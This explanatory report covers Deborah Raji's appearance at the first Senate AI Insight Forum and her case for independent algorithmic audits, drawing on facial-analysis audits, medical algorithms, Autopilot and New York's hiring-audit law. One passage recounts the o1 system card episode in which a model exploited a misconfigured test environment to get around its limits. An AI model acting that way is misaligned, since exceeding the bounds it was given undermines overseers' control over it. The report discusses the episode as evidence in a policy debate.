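# Deborah Raji's statement to the first Senate AI Insight Forum, September 2023

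## The forum, the speaker and the surviving record

On 13 September 2023 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a doctoral researcher in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation, spoke at the first of the United States Senate's AI Insight Forums. The forums were nine closed meetings between September and December 2023 at which senators heard from outside experts on artificial intelligence. Raji studies algorithmic auditing, the practice of checking whether an AI system works as its maker claims and treats people fairly. She argued that Congress should address the harm AI systems were already doing, that independent auditors should check those systems, and that companies' voluntary promises were no substitute. Most people in the room were far better known than she was, including Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI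 had released ChatGPT ten months earlier.

### Schumer's plan and the choice of forums

Chuck Schumer, a Democrat from New York, was then the Senate majority leader, the member with the most control over which bills reach the floor. In June 2023 he announced the SAFE Innovation framework, a set of policy objectives for AI. It was not a bill and put no duty on any company. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (of democracy) and explainability. Jalonick (2023), in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*, reported that Schumer was working on "exceedingly ambitious" bipartisan legislation and conceded that Congress was in many ways starting from scratch.

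Schumer told the guests on 13 September that he meant "innovation" in two senses (*Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*). Transformative innovation covered new cures, better education and national security. Sustainable innovation covered the tools and laws that would make AI systems more accountable, transparent and secure. Auditing would fall under sustainable innovation, though the word "auditing" does not appear in his prepared remarks.

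Schumer ran the project with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Before the forums, they held three briefings for senators only, the last of them classified, according to Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023).

Congress usually gathers expert opinion through committee hearings, where witnesses testify in public and members question them. Schumer thought hearings alone were not enough for AI. The four senators of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group gave their reasons in their May 2024 policy report, the Senate roadmap. AI did not fall neatly under any single committee, and the people who build, use and criticise it seldom talked to one another. The senators wanted them to have an "unvarnished discussion" in which experts could challenge each other. Fortune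 (2023) reported that Schumer compared the process to the one that produced the CHIPS and Science Act, the August 2022 law that put about $280 billion toward semiconductor manufacturing and research. He intended the committees to keep writing the bills, using what they learned from the forums.

This choice makes it harder to establish what Raji said. The forum gave a researcher the chance to contradict a chief executive to his face, with most of the Senate listening, but it left no transcript comparable to that of an ordinary hearing. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held such a hearing on AI legislation on 12 September, the day before the first forum, and anyone can read the full transcript.

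### The session of 13 September

The guests met in the Senate's Kennedy Caucus Room. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 22 guests and more than 65 senators, about two-thirds of the chamber. The organisers had allotted about six hours, twice the length of the second forum. They did not admit the press or the public, and the senators in the audience could not ask questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren and others objected to this arrangement. The four hosts moderated.

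Schumer opened by asking for help from the people who build AI systems, from sceptics in the labour and civil rights movements, and from sceptics inside the industry with the technical experience to say what might need changing. He called the group "very balanced". He told reporters afterwards that he had asked everyone whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that every hand went up (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*).

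That show of hands is the best-known event of the day, but it reveals little about what kind of regulation the guests wanted. A guest who wanted a licensing agency and a guest who wanted federal research money with a few light rules could both have raised a hand. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), reporting for the Associated Press that evening, wrote that the executives had "loosely endorsed" regulation and that there was little consensus on what it would look like. Miller also reported that guests disagreed about how to regulate. Some wanted Congress to create a new AI agency, while others wanted to work through existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory that writes technical standards. The forum also covered deepfakes in elections, high-risk uses of AI, jobs, national security and privacy. With 22 speakers and that many subjects, no one can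 have spoken for long on any of them.

Sources differ on the number of guests. Miller names 22 and describes about sixty percent of them as public figures from prominent technology companies. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22, about the same proportion. The Senate roadmap, however, lists 31 participants. The nine extra names all belong to organisations already represented on the shorter list. Brad Smith of Microsoft, for instance, appears alongside Satya Nadella, and Nick Clegg of Meta alongside Zuckerberg. The 22 may have been the invited speakers and the other nine colleagues who came with them, but at least one of the nine does not fit this explanation. He is Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry. The Center's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum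 in Washington* (2023) describes both Raskin and his co-founder Tristan Harris as invited speakers who gave statements. The roadmap does not explain the difference.

People then working for technology companies, together with Gates and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, made up 12 of the 22 names on the shorter list and 17 of the 31 on the longer one, or 55 percent of each. The remaining ten on the shorter list included three union presidents, the heads of two civil rights organisations, and the leaders of the film and aerospace trade associations. Raji was the only person on either list whose entry gives a university affiliation. Tech Policy Press' *September 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023) grouped her with the civil society representatives, under her Mozilla title.

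### Raji's work before the forum

Raji studied for a degree in engineering science at the University of Toronto from 2014 to 2019 and began her research on auditing before she finished it. Her curriculum vitae shows that she worked both inside a company and as an outside auditor almost from the start. In June 2018 she joined Google as a student researcher, through a mentorship programme that paired her with the company's Ethical AI team. In January 2019 she and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, presented an outside audit of commercial facial analysis products at a conference. Their paper, *Actionable Auditing*, examined what happens after researchers publicly name the companies whose products perform worse on some groups of people than on others. It won a best paper award at the conference.

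*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which Raji wrote with eight co-authors, came out of her time at Google and sets out a procedure for a company to audit its own systems from start to finish. She also wrote *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) with eight others, proposing standard documents to accompany machine learning models. She had therefore helped design a process for internal audits before she argued to senators for outside auditors. That experience does not make her right about the limits of internal auditing, but it makes it harder to dismiss her as someone who had never seen how a company does it.

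She then held short fellowships at the Partnership on AI, where she worked on transparency standards, and at New York University's AI Now Institute, where she worked on facial recognition and accountability. From October 2020 she spent a year as a fellow of the Algorithmic Justice League, designing systems to get reports of harm to auditors. She began her doctorate at Berkeley in 2021 and became a Mozilla fellow the same year. In 2022 she began leading Mozilla's Open Source Audit Tooling project, with a team of three research collaborators and two assistants. Her work there included advising a Mozilla fund on which outside teams to support in building audit tools. The fund supported five teams in the first round and eight in the second. At Stanford's RegLab she worked with legal scholars on proposals for regulating algorithm audits. She had made her position on audits public well before Schumer's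 invitation. In 2021 she gave a keynote at Stanford whose title called auditor access for third parties a "radical proposal".

People use "audit" for very different arrangements. An audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation using it, against a stated standard. In an internal audit, the company building or using the system does the check itself, as when a software firm tests its own hiring tool before selling it. In a contracted audit, the company hires and pays an outside firm. In an independent audit, or third-party audit, the auditor is an outsider who has no contract with the company, such as a university group or a newspaper testing a product already on the market. Auditor access means the data, the entry to the system and the legal protection that such an outsider needs to do the job. A company can grant access to its own staff and write it into a contract with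 a hired firm, but an independent auditor gets it only if the company is willing or the law requires it. This is why a researcher in Raji's field would have reason to address Congress.

### What the companies had promised

When the forum met, the main federal response to the newest AI systems was a set of voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House. Seven companies made them in July 2023, and eight more joined on 12 September, the day before the forum. The chief executives of three of those eight, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, attended the forum. Miller describes the commitments as ranging from telling users when AI had generated content to testing systems thoroughly before release.

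The commitments were non-binding. A company that tested badly or stopped testing would break its word but face no penalty under them. They also gave no regulator the power to look at the tests. In the terms above, a promise to test before release amounts to a promise of an internal audit, unless the company also opens the system to outsiders.

Schumer did not treat the promises as sufficient. He pointed to them after the session, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023), but that morning he had said that government must require safeguards because, even if some companies behave well, "there will always be rogue actors" and hostile foreign states. This argument concerns the firms that sign nothing. It does not address whether anyone should trust the signatories' own testing, which is the first question an auditor would ask. The forum produced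 no further promises.

### What survives of her statement

No public text of Raji's statement is known, and it is not certain that she submitted one. The four senators wrote in the Senate roadmap that an appendix lists the participants of all nine forums with links to their written statements. The appendix links statements for 20 of the 21 participants in the 24 October forum and includes links for the later forums, but it lists the 31 participants of the 13 September forum without any links. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Chuck Schumer's Senate office, collects the October texts, and no similar page is known for the first forum.

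The gap covers everyone from Musk to the president of the teachers' union, so it isn't specific to Raji. The organisers may not have asked for written texts until the second forum, or they may have collected them in September and not released them; the appendix would look the same in either case.

Some participants published their own accounts. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, issued a press release through the AFT after attending, under a heading that urged Congress not to leave oversight to the companies that created the technology, a position Raji also took. Harris and Raskin described their statements on their podcast five days later. Mozilla published a post about what its president, Mark Surman, told senators at the forum of 8 November, but no such post about Raji's appearance in September has surfaced. Her curriculum vitae lists her as a "principal participant" in the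 inaugural forum, but neither it nor her home page includes a statement. If she had a written text, its length, its structure and any numbered list of recommendations are therefore unknown.

The roadmap's three-sentence official summary of the first forum names no speaker and does not mention auditing. It reports that all attendees saw an important role for government in fostering innovation and setting guardrails.

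This report has to rely on three published pieces in place of the statement. The earliest is WIRED's *Inside the Senate's Private AI Meeting With Tech's Billionaire Elites*. The second is an interview Raji gave to MIT Technology Review. An aggregator's summary, Best of AI's *An inside look at Congress’s first AI regulation forum* (2023), dates the interview to 25 September, twelve days after the session. The third piece is an essay she published in The Atlantic in October.

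The three sources differ in how reliably they show what Raji said at the forum. WIRED's report is closest in time, but the forum barred the press, so any reporter's account of the discussion depends on what participants chose to pass on. The interview is Raji's own account, given after nearly two weeks of public argument about the meeting. The essay is the fullest record of her thinking that autumn, but it is the weakest evidence of what she said in the room because it can include points she had no time to make as one of 22 speakers. If the essay and one of the earlier accounts both include a point, it is fair to assume she made it to the senators. A point that appears only in the essay is safer to treat as her view in October 2023.

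## The argument that documented harms should come first

Raji said about 80 percent of her comments at the forum were fact-checking, so the senators heard her argument mostly as corrections to other guests' claims. Her October essay in The Atlantic sets out the argument as a whole. She argues that AI systems already in use often fail, and that the failures fall hardest on people who are poorly represented in the systems' data. Promises of miracles and warnings of catastrophe both distract lawmakers from these failures, so she thinks Congress should start with documented harms.

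Someone could agree with everything Raji said about faulty products and still think Congress should deal with extreme risks first, because the best-documented danger is not necessarily the worst.

### What it means for a system not to work

Raji had made the case about failure at length the year before, in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The paper objects that AI's critics, like its salespeople, tend to assume that a product works and go straight to asking whether it is fair, explainable or open to misuse. People who audit hiring software, for example, mostly check whether it selects enough candidates from legally protected groups, and rarely check whether high scores have anything to do with being good at the job.

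Raji and her co-authors wanted the question of whether a product works settled first because it is simpler. A regulator has to weigh the benefits of a working product against its harms, but a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh and should not be on sale.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality", which Raji co-wrote, concedes that it has no exact definition of "working". Vendors' own performance claims are a poor standard because vendors can set the bar too low. "Meeting expectations" is too broad, since almost every ethical complaint about AI would then count as a failure to work. The paper therefore starts from known failures. From a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, it selects the 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology itself had failed. Some of these systems attempted the impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. Others had engineering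 mistakes, broke down in real conditions, or were sold with inaccurate descriptions of what they could do.

The cases are often mundane. Idaho set limits on Medicaid help for people with disabilities using a formula whose designers had thrown out two-thirds of their records as erroneous before building it. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating on English exams and classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results. Experts later estimated the error rate at anywhere from 1 to 30 percent.

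The 283 cases illustrate many ways a system can fail, but they cannot be used to estimate how often systems fail, because the database came from journalists, who write about failures, and nobody keeps a matching list of systems that worked. "Often" is therefore the least supported word in Raji's argument. Her case for legal action does not depend on it, since a legislature should care when a state wrongly accuses thousands of people of fraud, however well other software performs.

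The paper's argument also has a practical advantage for lawmakers. Raji and colleagues write, "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find." The Federal Trade Commission can already act against misleading product claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Anti-discrimination law already requires a tool with unequal effects to predict what its user says it predicts. Even if Congress could not agree on a new AI agency, it could press existing agencies to use these powers.

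### The exchange about cancer

When an executive at the forum spoke of AI curing cancer, Raji pointed to medical systems that served Black and brown patients worse. They were talking about different systems, and both could have been right. Her reply gives a reason to ask which patients would benefit, and whether the hope of a cure justifies any leniency toward the companies now.

The best-known evidence for her point was a 2019 paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. It examined a widely used commercial software product that American hospitals use to choose patients with complex needs for programmes of extra care, where places are limited. Among patients with the same risk score, the Black patients were considerably sicker than the white ones. The software predicted what each patient would cost and treated cost as a measure of illness. Because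 the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, the software scored Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit stated in the study itself. The study supports what Raji told the executive better than it supports the explanation about poor representation. Black patients were in the data, but the data recorded unequal spending, so more records of the same kind would have reproduced the error. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later re-analysis, explains that the remedy was to predict something closer to medical need. The Senate AI Working Group later asked committees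 to promote "accurate and representative data" in health care, but that alone would not have caught the fault.

Poor data does cause the harm in other cases. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a risk score that underestimated the risk of Black participants, whose family history of disease was underreported. Black participants made up 66.1 percent of the half ranked at highest risk, and 74.4 percent when the score took race into account.

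Medical scores that don't use AI can also be biased. *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* compared a machine learning model with three established scores for predicting deaths in hospital. Two of the established scores showed significant racial bias, while the new model showed none and was more accurate overall. A hospital that rejected AI because of the Obermeyer study might go back to a score that is more biased and less accurate.

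The plainest failure in cancer care came from IBM, whose chief executive attended the forum. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson system. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, trace its weakness to a lack of patient records, which privacy law made unavailable. The adviser drew its recommendations from official guidelines and journal articles instead, and they were often too general to help. The project ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient. Watson's problem was whether it could help patients at all, rather than whether it served some worse than others. Miller reports that Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, drew this distinction at the fourth forum when he asked "do they work for anyone?" about tools that analyze videos of job candidates.

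Some medical AI now has much better evidence behind it. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common, though that difference could be due to chance. These results contradict any reading of Raji's remarks as a claim that medical AI does not work. They don't refute her narrower point, because a Swedish trial cannot settle how well the same system would read the scans of Black and brown women in American hospitals. Higher detection rates also don't establish that more patients are cured.

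### The exchange about Autopilot

Elon Musk warned the senators about risks to civilisation and, Fortune reported, told them they shouldn't worry about self-driving cars. When he spoke of AI overtaking the Chinese government, Raji asked about the safety of Autopilot, the driver-assistance system sold by his company, Tesla.

Raji knew the subject from a paper she wrote with Dobbe, for which they had studied the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates serious transport accidents. The paper lists their affiliation as the AI Now Institute, which Raji left in 2020, so they probably did the work about three years before the forum. Its main Autopilot case is a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky and hit it without braking or sounding a warning,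 killing the Tesla's driver.

Public reporting concentrated on what the car had failed to detect, while the NTSB put more weight on the driver's reliance on the system and on Tesla's method of keeping him attentive. That method monitored his contact with the steering wheel, and the investigators judged it ineffective. The driver could have taken over at any moment but was not ready to, because he did not understand the system's limits. The NTSB reached a similar view of the crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber's managers could check on their test drivers but rarely did.

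When the forum met, another agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had been investigating Autopilot for two years after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the system's warnings to inattentive drivers. The agency closed its investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. It then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

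In October 2023 a California jury cleared Tesla over a fatal crash. But in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo that killed a 22-year-old woman, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. The Miami verdict fits what Raji and colleagues expected in 2022. They wrote that defective software had never led to a products liability verdict, but they thought courts would have less trouble with software built into a physical product.

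The record shows that people died in a way investigators had described in 2017, and that the large recall came six years later. It does not establish that Autopilot is more dangerous than an unassisted driver. Tesla publishes figures with fewer crashes per mile when the system is on, but drivers use it mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer anyway, so the comparison is weak evidence. The record is a strong answer to "don't worry about self-driving cars", but it has no bearing on whether Musk was right about AI and the Chinese government.

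### Whether extreme risks can wait

The best argument for acting early on extreme risks is that a rule of starting with documented harms can't address harms that haven't happened yet, and some of those might leave nobody able to legislate afterwards. The senators heard this argument at their eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, where Schumer asked the 17 participants for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put his in double digits. He told Miller that the exact number hardly mattered, since odds anywhere between a coin flip and Russian roulette were unacceptable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Raji's university, said that people could safely be sceptical of the danger if they already knew how to keep such systems under control, and nobody in the room claimed to know how. The argument holds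 even if catastrophe is unlikely or distant, as long as safeguards take years to develop and the first failure could be impossible to recover from.

In 2022 Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of an intelligent machine "extremely premature", arguing that a system must work before it can work too well. That was fair for the products in their database, but newer systems have made it less convincing. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, a gold-medal score. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) describes a hacking test in which the target computer failed to start. The o1 model found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to launch a new copy of the target and read the answer from there. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but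 it is a documented case of an AI system getting around its limits, and a legislature that began strictly from the record would have to include it.

Several people in Raji's field held that talk of catastrophe was doing damage. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, warned in the institute's *Big Tech Moves Fast. DC Doesn’t* that fear of future harms can distract from what lawmakers could do now. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* added that nobody can disprove a threat that has not arrived, and that Sam Altman had signed a public warning of extinction while objecting to European rules about the present. Buolamwini (2023) pointed out in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* that a self-driving car with faulty pedestrian tracking can kill someone without being superintelligent.

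The forums give the distraction claim only modest support. One of the nine was about doomsday, and Miller lists just two senators there besides the hosts. Other sessions dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and high-impact uses such as hiring and health care. Russell noticed that the participants who put the chance of doom at zero were almost exactly those with money at stake, which suggests that much of the industry in that room did not think talk of catastrophe served its interests.

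One way to resolve the dispute is to argue that the same checks address both current harms and the risks of advanced AI. A duty to test systems before release, report accidents and allow outside inspection would expose a biased hospital algorithm and might also expose a dangerous model. Okezue Bell, president of the advocacy group Fidutam, said many participants at the eighth forum believed that dealing with near-term problems helps prevent long-term ones. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprints the taxonomy from the functionality paper in its section on faulty products. The Williston crash is also relevant to both debates, since people worried about advanced AI fear that a human who can stop a machine in theory will fail to do so in practice. Raji seems to have come to work on the basis that the two concerns are compatible. Her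 curriculum vitae lists her as a delegate to Britain's AI Safety Summit later in 2023 and a co-author of the International AI Safety Report of 2025.

The overlap has limits, because a model that gave accurate help with a biological weapon would pass a check on whether it works. The two kinds of danger may also need different tests for which systems the law covers. According to the Senate AI Working Group, experts at the forums proposed some schemes that sort AI systems by the computing power behind them and others that sort them by use. A computing threshold high enough to single out the most powerful models would miss a modest program like the one Obermeyer's team studied. A list of sensitive uses would catch that program but could miss a powerful general model that nobody had yet put to any of those uses.

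## The argument for independent audits over self-governance

At the forum, Raji responded to the claim that companies should lead the testing of AI systems because they built them and understand them best. She said that people affected by a system and people who study its effects have a different expertise that is just as necessary. She had expected to hear this claim. The Daily Beast reported that two weeks earlier she had complained online that the guest list included too few academics and advocacy groups. She suspected that many officials "falsely assume those groups are less familiar with the tech".

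The companies' claim is partly true. Developers know what data went into a system and can test it before it harms anyone, while outsiders usually begin testing after its release. But developers know less about what happens once a customer uses the system on people who never chose it. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give the example of policing software. Its makers attend to the police who buy it, though residents of the neighbourhoods it covers may want something different.

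Expertise alone doesn't settle who should do the testing, since a company could hire people who know those neighbourhoods. A conflict of interest is harder to fix by hiring. Raji and colleagues point to Google, which dismissed researchers on its AI ethics team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that later became central to its products. The team had hosted Raji as a student. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

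### How the Gender Shades audit worked

Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, best illustrates Raji's case. They tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. They chose these companies partly for their market share, and they included several because a company that sees its rivals fix a problem has a reason to act quickly.

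Buolamwini and Gebru could easily get access because all three companies sold the software through an online interface where any developer could submit a photograph and get a result. They used it as customers would, without seeing how the software worked inside. Even this kind of testing carries some legal risk, because an outside tester may break a company's terms of service or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law.

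According to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, the usual collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6 percent in a government benchmark and 86.2 percent in a research one), so a product could score well overall while failing badly on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Women made up 44.6 percent of it and darker-skinned people 46.4 percent. In May 2017 the three products misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women between 20.8 and 34.7 percent of the time, while all three had error rates below 1 percent for lighter-skinned men.

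The auditors followed a practice from computer security, where researchers warn a company about a flaw before they tell the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent IBM, Microsoft and Megvii the paper with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018. All three released new versions, IBM in 66 days and Microsoft and Megvii in about 190.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the error rates in percent. Where it shows two figures, the first is from May 2017 and the second from August 2018.

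| Company | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 → 1.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 6.2 → 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 → 17.0 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 12.1 → 4.4 |
| Face++ | 34.5 → 4.1 | 0.8 → 0.5 | 9.9 → 1.6 |
| Amazon (2018 only) | 31.4 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| Kairos (2018 only) | 22.5 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

The companies that Gender Shades named improved greatly, most of all for the group they had served worst. In 2018 the two newly tested companies, Amazon and Kairos, performed much as the named companies had a year earlier. This is good evidence that the audit made a difference, but it was not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows how fast they were improving without an audit. The named companies might have updated their products anyway, although IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced the new versions. The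 named companies could also have tuned their software to the kind of photograph used in the audit, because Gender Shades explained how to rebuild its photo collection.

IBM also ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. The figures differ largely because IBM counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99 percent confidence. Both figures are honest, but a customer who acts on every answer will see an error rate closer to 16.97 percent. IBM's engineers presumably understood their product far better than Raji did, yet they still reported the measure that made it look better, which is a stronger argument for outside testing than any based on expertise.

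But the repairs were narrow. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. NIST had tested facial recognition regularly for years but, according to Raji and colleagues, had not measured such differences until Gender Shades prompted it to. IBM's effort to diversify its data created another problem because it used Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

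### What outside auditors would need

Gender Shades was among the easiest kinds of independent audit. Someone who suspects bias in a welfare agency's fraud score can't open an account and test it. Raji's research deals with this harder case. The proposals below come from her 2021 and 2022 work, and no surviving record shows her presenting them to the senators in this detail.

*Radical Proposal* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes the plan Raji presented at the institute's autumn conference. A national reporting system would collect incidents of harm, so that auditors would know where to look first. An oversight board would certify auditors, set standards for their work and supervise it. Companies would have to give certified auditors data, and a regulator would handle the exchange. Raji thought the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could do much of this,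 since it already had powers to obtain information from companies, a database of incidents and a process for vetting outside auditors. She also wanted legal protection for auditors, because some companies had used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop them from gathering data.

The following year she and three Stanford co-authors looked at how audits work in other fields, including finance, health care and environmental protection. Every system they surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information, such as a right to enter a building and inspect its records. Outsiders who examine AI products usually have no comparable access. Nearly all the systems also had specific standards. Organic food inspectors, for instance, check producers against a federal rule.

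Raji and colleagues contrast this with ESG auditing, which checks companies' environmental, social and governance claims. ESG covers so much, from global warming to executive pay, that a company can be certified without improving its practices. They conclude that an audit scheme needs a sensible way to pick targets, auditors whose selection and pay don't depend on the company, access for those auditors, clear standards, and publication of the results. They also think audits alone are unlikely to hold anyone to account, because a company may ignore a finding or use a favourable one as advertising. Clearview AI, a facial recognition firm, claimed perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union while facing legal action over how it had collected images of people's faces.

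Certification is the most awkward part of the plan. Raji conceded in 2021 that auditors had no professional code and no agreed idea of a thorough audit. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini likewise describe AI audits as poorly defined. Without standards, "audited" can mean almost anything. But a certification board strict enough to keep out bad auditors might also keep out the journalists and community groups who first found many of the problems. Raji and her co-authors objected when Europe's Digital Services Act gave outside access only to academic researchers. One option would be to require certification only for access to confidential data, such as patients' records, and to protect anyone who tests a product already on public sale.

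### Whether outsiders can police giant companies

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute was disappointed by how much Schumer's effort seemed to rely on audits. She said audits leave under-resourced outsiders to police companies worth billions, which she called "a fairly weak foundation". She preferred direct restrictions and pointed to local bans on facial recognition. A ban has the advantage of requiring no access to the software and no argument about error rates.

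Audits and bans can work together, though. Campaigners used Gender Shades in their case against police use of facial recognition, and Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop selling the technology to law enforcement. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial justice, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. The protests probably mattered more than the audit, but the audit had given critics specific evidence to cite. Bans also suit only some products. When hospitals predict which patients are getting worse, people generally want accurate predictions rather than a ban.

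Myers West's point about money is harder to answer. A legal right to data doesn't fund its analysis. Raji's own auditing work depended on philanthropy. Raji's curriculum vitae lists a $500,000 MacArthur Foundation grant in 2022 and a Mozilla fellowship worth $120,000 a year, which are large sums for a doctoral student but trivial for Google.

If the law instead makes companies buy audits, the business may go to firms that already know how to please corporate clients. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts the big four accounting firms among the contractors that sell audits as a service, and argues that a working system also needs audits by researchers and civil society. A regulator could partly address both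 concerns by collecting a levy from the industry and paying it out to auditors, but Congress would have to create the levy.

### Who decides what the audit asks

A well-funded auditor can still ask the wrong question. In *The urgent need for accountability in predictive AI*, his written statement to the senators, Narayanan (2023) said there did not appear to be any peer-reviewed evidence that any automated hiring tool works. Two leading tools had undergone bias audits, but the scope of those audits carefully excluded whether the tools worked. The omission matters because a worthless tool that picked candidates at random would treat every group alike and could therefore pass a bias audit.

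He contrasted this with a case in which outsiders did ask whether a product worked. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic put its accuracy at 76 to 83 percent. By the time an independent evaluation found 63 percent, hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool. Accuracy here means how often the software gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would score 50 percent. Narayanan noted that none of those hospitals had challenged Epic's figure, which suggests that customers can't be relied on to check either.

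Narayanan's criticism is therefore an argument for better audits. He told the senators that internal auditing was not sufficient, cited *Outsider Oversight* in support, and asked for standards of effectiveness alongside tests for discrimination. Raji would have disagreed with little of this, since she had made the same complaint about hiring audits the year before.

New York City has tried requiring audits by law, and the results are poor. The city began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023, two months before the forum. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an outside auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The law sets no minimum score and does not require a test of whether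 the tool picks good employees. The auditor is "independent" under the law, but the employer or the vendor usually hires and pays the auditor, so in practice this is a contracted audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required postings. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the rules cover only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, so each employer judges whether its own software counts. An outsider who finds no posting cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

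The city has also struggled to tell them apart. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

A defender of Raji's position can fairly answer that Local Law 144 lacks most of what she asked for. The law gives outsiders no access to the tools, its enforcement depends heavily on complaints from candidates who may not know that software rejected them, and a bad audit result has no automatic consequence. This reply would be more convincing with an example of an AI audit law that met her conditions and worked, but *Outsider Oversight* has to borrow its models from other industries. New York's experience does show that writing "independent audit" into a statute achieves little by itself.

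Full compliance would not have caught everything either. In May 2026 Stanford HAI announced what it called the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in real use, by Rishi Bommasani, Sarah Bana and colleagues. They found that the tools can produce racial bias and "systemic rejection". An audit of one employer's results could miss an applicant whom the same software rejects everywhere.

### Access to general-purpose models

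Most of Raji's examples concern software built for a single task. General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT are in one way easier to audit, because anyone can open an account and ask questions, much as Buolamwini and Gebru did. But customers see only the finished product, so an auditor needs the company's help to learn what a model can do with its safeguards removed or how it behaved before release.

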